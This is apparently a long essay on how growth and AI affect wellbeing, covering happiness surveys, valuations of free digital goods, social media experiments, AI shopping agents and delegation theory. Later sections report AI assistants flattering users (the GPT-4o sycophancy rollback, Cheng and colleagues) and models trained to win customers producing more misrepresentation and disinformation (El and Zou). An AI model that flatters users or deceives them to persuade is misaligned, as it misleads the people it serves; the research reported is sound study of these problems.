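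The main long-run estimates are well below the others, and the true long-run effect may be zero. But happiness trends based on a few surveys per country are noisy, and a statistically insignificant estimate is evidence against an effect of 0.3 only if its margin of error excludes 0.3.

Even the more favourable estimates imply that growth raises life satisfaction only modestly. At 0.4 points per log unit of income, a tenfold rise in everyone's income would raise average satisfaction by about 0.9 points. Incomes would take nearly a century to grow that much at 2.4 per cent a year, and about 25 years at 10 per cent. A person would need to become about 270,000 times richer to go from 5 to 10 on the ladder through income alone. To transform how people rate their lives, very fast growth from AI would therefore have to continue for a long time or improve life in ways that income does not capture.

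Countries also vary widely around these averages. In O'Connor's figures, Nigeria's GDP per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while its average life satisfaction fell. Brazil's GDP per head more than doubled, and its life satisfaction rose modestly. O'Connor cites work by Mikucka and colleagues showing that happiness is more likely to rise with growth where income inequality is stable or falling and people's trust in one another does not decline. Easterlin concluded that full employment and safety nets make countries happier.

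### Whether people use the same scale

A rating of 7 may not mean the same thing in different decades, though both sides assume it does. Someone who rated their life 7 in 1960, with no central heating, might also rate a much more comfortable life 7 in 1990 because their idea of the best possible life has changed.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, try to correct for changes in how people use the rating scale, using surveys that also asked people to rate their lives as they had been some years earlier. Suppose people gave an average score of 7 five years ago and give 7 again today, but now rate their lives of five years ago at 6. On today's scale, their lives have improved by a point. With this correction, Prati and Senik find that Americans' wellbeing rose on a par with GDP from the 1950s to the early 2000s.

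The result depends on people's memories, which Prati and Senik acknowledge can be biased. People who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it felt. O'Connor points out that reported happiness has shown a lasting rise in many countries, so shifting standards don't always cancel out improvements. Surveys also can't settle whether it counts as progress when people's lives get better but they feel no more satisfied, because that depends on how wellbeing is defined.

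### A measure that adds health, leisure and inequality

In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2016) measure welfare without satisfaction scores. They imagine a person who will live in some country without knowing whether they will be rich or poor there, or how long they will live. France's consumption-equivalent welfare, λ, is the factor by which consumption in the United States would have to be multiplied for this person to be indifferent between living there and living in France.

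To calculate it, they give each year of life a value that depends on consumption and leisure, subtract something for inequality, and multiply by life expectancy. In a simplified form:

ln λ = (e − e₀)/e₀ × u + ln(c/c₀) + (v − v₀) − ½(σ² − σ₀²)

Here, e is life expectancy, u is the value of a year of life, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure and σ² is the variance of log consumption. The subscript 0 marks the United States. Inequality lowers welfare because an extra dollar helps someone with little consumption more than someone with a lot.

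Suppose people in another country live 4 per cent longer, and a year of life has a value of 5 in these units. That adds 0.20. If their average consumption is 20 per cent lower, that subtracts 0.22. More leisure might add 0.05, and a variance lower by 0.2 adds 0.10. The total is 0.13, so λ is about 1.14, which means that people in that country are about 14 per cent better off despite consuming less.

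In Jones and Klenow's detailed sample of 13 countries, French income per head was 67 per cent of the American level, but French welfare was 92 per cent, because the French lived longer, worked less and were more equal. South Africa's income was 16 per cent of the American level and its welfare only about 7 per cent, with short lives and extreme inequality. The median gap between the two measures was about 35 per cent. The correlation between welfare and GDP per head was still 0.98, because incomes in the sample differ by a factor of more than 70, so even large gaps barely lower it. GDP is therefore a poor guide to whether France is better off than the United States, even though it works well for comparing France with Malawi.

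### Valuing free digital goods

Like GDP, Jones and Klenow's measure largely misses free digital services because it values consumption by what people spend. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) estimated what such services are worth by offering people money to give them up.

In their main experiment, the researchers offered each participant a randomly chosen payment to give up Facebook for a month. They used the share who accepted at each price to estimate a demand curve. They carried out a randomly chosen fraction of the choices for real, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

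In their larger surveys, which involved no real payments, the median American wanted about $17,500 to give up all search engines for a year, $8,400 to give up email and $3,600 to give up digital maps. The figures for all eight kinds of service add up to about $32,000, roughly the median American's personal income at the time. This total is not a sensible estimate of what the internet adds to welfare, because people can ask for more than they could pay, and losing one service is worse if the others are gone too. But even a small fraction of it would be a large benefit missing from GDP.

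Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the method to generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). American users wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. With about 82 million adult users, that implied a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for the main providers. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* estimated that the surplus had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, or a little over half a per cent of American GDP.

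These estimates support the view that buyers already get far more value from AI than its sales figures reflect. But they have a bias that is hard to remove, because they measure how much one person would need to be paid to go without a service while everyone else keeps it. That amount can reflect a real benefit or the disadvantage of falling behind. A student might demand $98 to give up her AI assistant mainly because her classmates would keep theirs. Experiments with social media have found that some users would prefer a product not to exist.

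### The first years of widespread AI

American labour productivity rose 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, well above the average of about 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019 but close to the average since 1947. Economists cannot yet say how much of the rise comes from AI, since productivity also depends on investment, the business cycle and which workers have jobs.

Buyers of AI have clearly gained from falling prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, it cost 0.04 cents. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls from about threefold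 on one mathematics benchmark to as much as a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

Prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available. Roodman and Bye think this may be because companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. Competition of this kind is how a market should pass gains on to buyers. Some of the fall may instead reflect investors' willingness to cover losses, in which case prices could rise again.

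A price that falls more than 700-fold does not make buyers 700 times better off. Suppose a firm used to buy 10,000 answers a month at 30 cents each. The same answers now cost $4 a month instead of $3,000, so the firm gains at least $2,996. If it now buys a million answers, each extra answer is worth less than 30 cents to it, or it would have bought them before. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, where a firm may still have to pay someone to check the answers.

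Workers' gains are much harder to find. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but only 3 to 7 per cent of that gain reached them as higher earnings. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that, after late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by more than a tenth relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline.

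*Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) followed German workers from 2000 to 2020. On average, those in occupations more exposed to AI had no worse life satisfaction or mental health than others, and their physical health improved somewhat, perhaps because their jobs became less strenuous. When the researchers instead used workers' own reports of exposure, they found small declines in life and job satisfaction. Most of this period came before generative AI, so the study is better evidence about earlier forms of automation.

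*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compared 417 occupations using estimates from 2013 and 2023 of how easily machines could do the work. In the 2013 estimates, the most exposed jobs tended to be those that people found least satisfying and meaningful. In the 2023 estimates, this relation weakened or even reversed, and teachers and therapists were among those exposed. The comparison shows which jobs AI might take over but doesn't measure how using AI affects the people in them. For example, a teacher might enjoy the job more if AI did the marking, or less if it also gave the lessons.

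### Applying the record when people do little of the work

Almost all the growth in these data reached people through wages as well as prices. If AI did most of the work, output could grow quickly without the income going to the same people. The economist Alex Imas argues that even if automation never makes GDP fall, many displaced workers could end up much worse off while GDP grows.

Because satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, average income can grow while average satisfaction stays the same. If half the population's income doubles and the other half's is cut in half, average income rises by 25 per cent, but one group gains 0.3 points of satisfaction and the other loses 0.3. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) presents a model in which output rises while the wages of workers whom AI can replace fall, and the wages of those who help to build AI rise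 faster than output. The total gain is large enough that taxes and transfers could leave every worker better off, but the market would not make those transfers on its own. The gains from past growth were also shared unevenly, but a fall in labour's share of income would make the historical average a less reliable guide.

Work affects wellbeing through more than income. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, found that losing a job lowers Germans' life satisfaction by far more than the lost income can explain. Jones and Klenow's formula would not capture this loss, because it counts every hour without work as leisure, even for people who want a job. If AI replaced all jobs and transfers kept everyone's consumption the same, welfare as measured by the formula would rise.

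In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that when long-term unemployed Germans reached retirement, their life satisfaction rose substantially, although their daily lives and incomes changed little. They seem to have been hurt by failing to meet the expectation that they should work, and that expectation could fade if most people stopped working. But retirees can look back on a working life, unlike a generation that never had jobs. No country has yet had such a generation alongside incomes several times higher than today's, so neither the relationship between income and life satisfaction nor the evidence on retirement has been tested in conditions close to these.

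## When buying something shows that it is good for the buyer

Surveys of life satisfaction are slow and noisy, so economists usually judge whether a product serves people by whether people buy it. They call this revealed preference, the inference that people prefer what they choose to what they could have chosen instead. If a family can afford either a tutoring app or a swimming class and picks the app, an economist infers that the family prefers the app. Later choices can contradict the inference. If the family picks the class next month, when both are still affordable and nothing else has changed, no fixed set of preferences explains both choices.

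We have good reasons to trust buyers' choices as a guide to what is good for them. Parents know things about their child that no official could find out, such as how she copes when she gets an answer wrong. They also have more reason to think about a purchase than about a survey answer, because the purchase costs them money. Most purchases also repeat, and a family that renews an app for a third year has had two years to find out whether it works. Relying on choices also means that nobody has to decide what a good life is before a shop can stock both hymn books and horror films.

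Consistent choices show that a person is pursuing something, but not that it is good for them. A smoker who buys a packet every morning is consistent, but smoking harms them. Choices are a poor guide to wellbeing when buyers cannot judge what they are getting, when they give in to something they had planned to resist, or when they buy mainly because everyone else has.

### Products that look better than they are

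Buyers who make a bad purchase can usually learn from it and not repeat it. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that can delay this learning without lying. The platform offers a user one product at a time and sets its price. Each product is either good, worth 1 to the user, or bad, worth 0. Only a bad product produces bad news, and when it eventually does, the user stops paying for it. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive feature hides the bad news for a while. One example is a mobile game with beautiful graphics and easy early wins.

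The user knows that some products are glossy but not which ones. Before AI, the platform does not know either. It charges what the user thinks the product is worth on average, so the user breaks even, and it keeps offering the product that the user thinks is most likely to be good until bad news arrives. With AI, the platform can learn from the behaviour of similar people which products will be glossy for this user. The user does not realise this, so infers nothing from what the platform chooses to offer.

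Suppose half of all products are good, a quarter are bad but glossy, and a quarter are bad and not glossy. A platform that can spot the glossy products can steer the user away from them. Two-thirds of the remaining products are good, but the user still pays a starting price of only 0.5, so the platform's data make the user better off. The platform can instead offer the user a glossy product, which is worth nothing. As long as no bad news arrives, the user becomes more confident and the platform can raise the price. If the gloss never wears off, the price climbs from 0.5 towards 0.67.

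Which course is more profitable depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, the user soon finds the fault and stops buying, so the platform earns more by offering products that are likely to be good. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in this case AI raises both the platform's profit and the user's welfare. If the gloss lasts long enough, profit still rises, but the user's welfare falls by more than the platform gains.

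More choice can leave users worse off. In the example, the chance that at least one product is glossy is 44 per cent with two products and 94 per cent with ten. Adding a product lowers the user's expected welfare when gloss lasts, users have little idea which products are better, and the platform already has enough products. In ordinary economic theory, by contrast, an extra option cannot hurt a buyer who is free to ignore it.

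These results depend heavily on the user's naivety. If users understood what the platform knew, they could treat any surprising offer as a warning, and the platform might be unable to use its information at all. The model also has only one platform, so no rival can win customers by being more honest. It contains no data on how long gloss lasts in real markets. A buyer finds out within a week whether a torch works, needs longer to judge a tutoring app, and may wait decades to learn whether a pension was a good one.

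### Using an app more than one intended

Even a well-informed buyer can choose something they had planned to avoid. An internality is a harm that a person's choice causes them and that they fail to take into account, such as being tired the day after a late night on the phone.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for internalities among about 2,000 American adults recruited in 2020 through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed software that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39 per cent. Between three and six weeks after the payments ended, the difference was still 12 minutes a day. Using these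 apps today therefore makes people use them more later, which economists call habit formation.

Habits can be harmless, as with a daily walk, so the researchers tested for self-control problems by giving another random group a tool for setting daily time limits. Once a person reached their limit, the tool blocked the app, and in most cases they could not override it immediately. Nobody paid participants to use the tool, yet 78 per cent set limits that constrained them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Someone who always did what they had planned would have no reason to pay for such a tool, but participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

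Self-control problems also strengthen the habit, which leads to more use later. Allowing for this, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for an average of 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use. The amount varied widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

*Digital addiction*, a follow-up by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates the resulting loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for all American users of social media. Spread over 48 minutes of excess use a day, that is about 28 cents an hour. The loss is low because people would cut the hours they value least, many of which are nearly worth the time. Other estimates put the consumer surplus from a single platform at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, so people can use a product far more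 than they would like and still be glad to have it.

The participants were volunteers, and the study took place early in the pandemic, before short videos spread to most platforms. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased. They also guided participants through setting their limits, and they think offering the tool without this guidance would have had a smaller effect.

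### Products people would rather nobody used

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, point out that the usual valuations of free products assume people lose nothing by being left out. They separate two kinds of surplus:

individual surplus = product market surplus − value of being a non-user while others use it

Individual surplus measures how much better off a person is using a product than if they alone stopped using it. Product market surplus measures how much better off they are than if nobody had it. If being left out is unpleasant, individual surplus is larger because it includes the benefit of avoiding that. A person can then gain from using a product and still wish that it did not exist.

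In the summer of 2023, the researchers tested this on American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They first asked how much each student would want to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. They then asked the same question again, but told the student to assume that the researchers had also asked every other participating student at the university to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much it would be worth to the student to have every participating student's account deactivated, including their own, with the researchers paying the others. The students' answers could have real consequences, because the researchers said they would carry out one of the two large-scale versions if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university.

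| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to quit when others had also been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

By the formula above, being the only student without TikTok is worth about −$79, because −24 − (−79) = 55. The equivalent figure for Instagram is −$53. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average amount students would pay to turn off TikTok rises to $43 when non-users are included.

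One alternative explanation is that students simply dislike technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. To check this, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps, which should do little harm to people who don't use them. Students valued these apps less when everyone would lose them, but still wanted substantial payments to give them up. When the researchers asked students why they used a social media platform they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

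The sample is a serious weakness, because only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused probably value the platforms more. Even so, 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. Students also thought the large-scale Instagram study had only about a 45 per cent chance of going ahead, although those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

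If the finding holds more widely, a firm can increase demand for its product by making life worse for people who do not buy it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the green bubbles in which iPhones display messages from Android phones may work this way.

### Small average effects and large valuations

Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow ran the best-known test of whether leaving a platform makes people happier. They recruited about 2,700 American Facebook users and offered $102 to a random group of those willing to deactivate their accounts for that amount during the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with family and friends and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations on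 an index, even though the median user had wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for those four weeks.

A much larger experiment before the 2020 election recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, according to Northeastern University. One group stayed off the platform for six weeks, and the other stayed off for only the first week. Allcott and colleagues estimated the benefit of the additional five weeks at about 0.05 standard deviations.

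These results fit a favourable view of social media, in which people lose a little peace of mind but gain news, entertainment and company that they value far more. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, disagrees. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (2026), he argues that many people use social media because others do, and that they know they would be better off if people used it less. He notes that people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand to stop, and suggests that many may think they are wasting their time. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, even for a coffee mug.

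Whether 0.09 standard deviations is small depends on the comparison. If the effect applied fully to life satisfaction, it would be about 0.18 points on a 0–10 ladder, assuming a standard deviation of 2 points. A 57 per cent rise in income would have about the same effect, at 0.4 points per unit of log income. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* describes an argument by HLI, a research group, that even an effect of this size could add up to substantial harm across millions of young users. But these indices combine several feelings. In the 2020 phone study, most of the improvement came from better concentration, and the researchers found no significant change in happiness or life satisfaction. Nobody knows whether such gains would last for years, as the effect of a higher income might.

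Most of these experiments studied adults, so the argument about children is separate. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, assemble seven lines of evidence, including surveys of teenagers, companies' internal documents and natural experiments, and conclude that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents. The World Happiness Report (2026) complicates any simple account. Young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than they were 15 years ago, but elsewhere their happiness has not fallen relative to adults', even though social media is equally common there.

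Deactivation experiments cannot settle this either, because most participants' friends stay on the platform. A teenager who quits alone may feel calmer but miss a party her classmates arranged online. If the whole class quit, they would arrange the party some other way, so quitting together could benefit them more than these trials can detect.

### Assistants that tell people what they want to hear

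An AI assistant can adapt to each user in a way that a news feed cannot, and its makers can train it directly on what users like. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited flattery. Users who tested the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements looked good.

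Users' short-term approval was therefore a proxy that failed once OpenAI trained on it more heavily. The company quickly reversed the change, partly because users complained, which shows that customers can punish obvious flattery, but subtler flattery may survive. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with an assistant. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

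Here the customer prefers the product that serves them worse, at least if making up with a friend would be good for them. It might not be, since some people apologise too easily. The experiments measured intentions after a short exchange, so they cannot show how many friendships end because of an assistant.

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. In a four-week trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or two kinds of voice, and for different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in separate experiments that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Both findings could be true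 if conversations with an AI relieve loneliness briefly but replace friendships that would relieve it for longer.

How a firm earns its money affects which of these outcomes it has reason to care about. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertising in ChatGPT for American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said it would label the adverts, keep them separate from the answers, and not let advertisers influence the answers. Anthropic said the same month that its assistant, Claude, would continue not to carry advertising.

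*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer subscriptions. In the model, a platform offers entertainment mixed with advertising, and some users overestimate how informative the adverts are. Users are worse off when the platform earns money from advertising rather than subscriptions, partly because it then targets these users intensely.

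Companies that run AI assistants could face a similar incentive, because a company that earns money from each advert gains from every additional conversation. Under a flat subscription, each additional conversation instead costs the company money for computing power. But subscribers who feel flattered may be slower to cancel, so the company may still have a reason to please them, even though it has no reason to maximise their hours of use. Advertising also pays for free access, which matters to people who could not afford a subscription.

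### When an AI does the buying

When an AI agent shops for someone, the purchase reflects the agent's goal and information, so it no longer directly reveals that person's preferences. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect such agents to bring real markets closer to textbook markets in one respect, because they make it easy to search and compare prices. But nobody can specify in advance what they would want in every situation, so an agent's choices will sometimes differ from the ones its user would have made.

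When agents shop for households, their mistakes can cause two distortions. First, at given prices, a household ends up with a worse basket of goods than it could have had. Second, the mistakes can move prices so that they no longer reflect how much people want things, which affects everyone, including people who do their own shopping. The effect on prices disappears if each buyer is too small to influence them and the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero, but the household with the wrong basket is still worse off.

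Suppose a million households each want 10 bags of coffee a year, and their agents' orders are typically off by 3 bags in either direction. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by about 3,000 bags out of 10 million, or 0.03 per cent, which would barely affect the price. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because many agents run on the same underlying model, the total is typically off by about 9.5 per cent. Adding more households would barely reduce this percentage, because the shared part of the error does not average out. Errors would also fail to average out if someone had found a way to make most agents favour one brand.

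Agents' purchases can also be biased even when their estimates of value are right on average. Suppose a gadget costs £50, 100 households value it at £60 and 900 value it at £40. In each group, one agent in ten overestimates the gadget's value to its household by £15, one in ten underestimates it by £15, and the rest are right. Ninety agents then buy the gadget for households that value it at £60, and another 90 buy it for households that value it at £40. Only the 100 households that value it above its price should have it, so sales are 80 per cent too high.

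Mistakes can sometimes help buyers. Hadfield and Koh describe research in which distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall, and a model in which an AI biases its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price. For example, suppose that Ann would pay £10 for a product, Ben would pay £4, and the product costs nothing to produce. A seller that charges everyone the same price earns £10 by selling only to Ann and £8 by selling to both, so it charges £10. If Ann's agent refuses to pay more than £6, the seller does best by charging £4. Ann gains £6 because her agent would have refused some prices that she was willing to pay.

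Agents that bargain could destroy some of these gains. A negotiator who is less desperate for a deal usually gets a better one, and people can choose an AI's preferences more freely than a human negotiator's. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £70 for a used bicycle and the seller would accept as little as £50, so a sale creates £20 of gains. If each tells their agent to secure at least £15 of those gains, there is no sale. Hadfield and Koh warn that a race to build tougher agents could waste gains in this way.

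Easy search also has limits. *Goodhart's Law in Markets with Superhuman AI* cites a model in which AI "clones" search for partners, such as friends or employees, on people's behalf. When enough different qualities matter, people do better by meeting two candidates in person than by having slightly inaccurate clones search an unlimited number. This limit is more likely to apply to choosing a school, which involves many qualities, than to buying batteries, which involves few.

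### What the welfare theorem requires of delegation

Perrier proves a version of the first welfare theorem for economies in which AI agents choose for people. The theorem depends on seven conditions, and a shopping assistant could violate most of them.

| Condition | How a shopping assistant could break it |
|---|---|
| It is settled before trading whose welfare counts | People disagree over whether the assistant has welfare of its own |
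| Every right that affects people's autonomy has a price, an owner or protection | The assistant passes on a record of its user's habits that no rule covers |
| The assistant's goal matches its user's welfare, or something corrects the difference | The assistant earns commission on certain brands |
| Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or wants without compensation or oversight | A seller's chatbot persuades the user to want an upgrade |
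| Buyers can verify quality, origin and liability | AI-written reviews look just like real ones |
| Everyone takes prices as given and chooses what is best for them | One company's assistants coordinate their orders to move prices |
| There is always some small change that each person would like | This is a standard assumption, and assistants make little difference to it |

An imperfect assistant can still meet the condition on goals. Suppose a traveller values hotel A at £80 and hotel B at £83, both hotels charge the same, and an assistant receives £5 in commission for booking A. It books A, and the traveller loses £3. If the assistant must pay £5 for each booking at A, it will book B. In general, such a charge works if every choice that looks best to the assistant after paying it is also among the best for the user. To achieve this in practice, Perrier suggests liability, audits and disclosure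 of how developers score an assistant's choices.

Perrier also uses the gap D = U − W, between the assistant's score for a choice and the user's welfare, to derive a limit on how much an imperfect assistant can cost its user. The assistant picks the option with the highest score, so the option it picks must score at least as high as the one that is best for the user. Substituting W + D for U and rearranging gives:

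welfare lost ≤ D(option picked) − D(best option) ≤ 2 × the largest error

If the assistant never misjudges a basket of shopping by more than £3, the basket it picks is worth at most £6 less to its user than the best one. The loss reaches £6 only if the assistant underrates the best basket by £3 and overrates the one it picks by £3. An assistant that overrates every basket by exactly £3 does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

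The limit covers the largest error among all the options the user could afford, so it can be very loose. An assistant that searches a million products has more chances to find one it badly misjudges, especially if sellers design products to appeal to it. If the assistant passes the job to other agents, their errors can add up. For example, a household's assistant might overrate a brand by £2 and use a shopping agent that overrates it by another £1. Errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

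Economists may object that conflicts of interest, manipulation and hidden quality are ordinary market failures that existed long before AI. Perrier accepts this but replies that AI changes how common and how large they are. The theorem cannot establish that claim, because it does not cover how often such failures occur. When one of its conditions fails, the market outcome is no longer guaranteed to be efficient, but people are not necessarily worse off.

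### Who decides what is good for the buyer

Governments and AI developers still have strong reasons not to overrule people's choices. In the 2020 phone study, about 42 per cent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. A limit that suited the average user would restrict these people without benefiting them. In the college experiment, four in ten TikTok users would not have paid to turn the platform off. An official who sees only averages cannot tell these people apart from those who want help, and does not suffer the consequences of a mistake.

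Anyone who overrules people's choices needs another measure of what is good for them, and Goodhart's law applies to that measure too. An AI that maximised its user's reported life satisfaction might discourage her from taking a difficult degree or caring for a dying parent. It could also raise her score by persuading her to expect less. A market at least lets a dissatisfied customer leave, but leaving may be impossible if every assistant maximises the same measure.

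People also value making their own decisions, and Perrier treats this freedom as part of welfare itself. If a machine prevents all of someone's bad purchases, she gets less practice at judging for herself. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls on developers to build AI that actively helps people flourish, but acknowledges that such a system could push users towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness.

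This objection is much weaker against the best evidence that people's choices fail them. In the phone study, participants set their own limits and gave up money to keep them. In the college experiment, students said what they would pay for everyone to quit. Both studies compare two choices by the same person, so neither relies on an outsider to judge what is good for that person. Unlike a voluntary time limit, turning off a platform for everyone would still override the students who want to keep it.

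Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish "consented guidance", in which users ask a system to help them act on their deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. Users who consent may still set a limit in the morning and resent it at night. Economists tend to favor the morning plan because temptation influenced it less, but people can also plan too little fun.

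Flattery is a harder case, because participants liked the flattering assistant and wanted to use it again. Anyone who calls that a mistake has to decide that repairing a friendship matters more than feeling vindicated. A user could make that decision for herself by telling her assistant in advance to challenge her when she seems to be in the wrong. But if she later gets furious with her sister and tells the assistant to take her side, it would have to decide which instruction to follow.

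## How AI can raise a firm's profit without serving its customers

Firms increasingly use AI to write, price and promote the offers that buyers choose from. A firm can earn more by using AI to make a better or cheaper product, which benefits its customers. But it can also earn more by using AI to deceive buyers, charge them more for the same thing, or take business from a rival that would have served them just as well. An owner who looks only at profit cannot tell which of these an AI agent has done.

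### Training AI to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training an AI model to win customers also makes it less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to win people over while staying true to the source material.

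Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the customers, voters and readers, in 20 roles such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, the model being trained wrote competing pitches, and each simulated customer chose one and explained why. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains it to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning behind it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each customer would say about the pitches. After training on 1,024 products, candidates or articles, each model wrote pitches for 1,024 new ones, and GPT-4o checked these pitches for harmful content.

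In the table, the gain in wins is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50 per cent. The other rows show the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: gain in wins | – | +0.1 | +0.5 | – | +6.3 | +5.9 |
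| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: gain in wins | – | +2.4 | +3.0 | – | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: gain in wins | – | +5.4 | +7.5 | – | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
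| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most harms rose with training. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts had the largest relative increase, nearly tripling from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. In Llama's posts, however, disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent while the posts became more popular.

El and Zou's abstract combines some gains and harms from different experiments. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 per cent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Mixing results in this way doesn't always exaggerate the harm, since Llama's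 own election disinformation rose slightly more than the reported Qwen figure.

Percentage increases also make rare events look dramatic. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent under rejection fine-tuning, or about five more pitches in 1,024. The flagged claims cannot explain most of the extra sales either. With text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rose by about 0.3 percentage points and its win rate by 5.9. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, the other 5.6 points must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. A firm that filtered out the false claims could therefore keep most of the benefit.

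The harms are also defined more narrowly than their names suggest. GPT-4o counted a text as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source. This test caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would miss a false claim without a number and would flag a true figure that the writing model added from memory. The check on sales pitches was broader, covering unfair or deceptive practices. It caught a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

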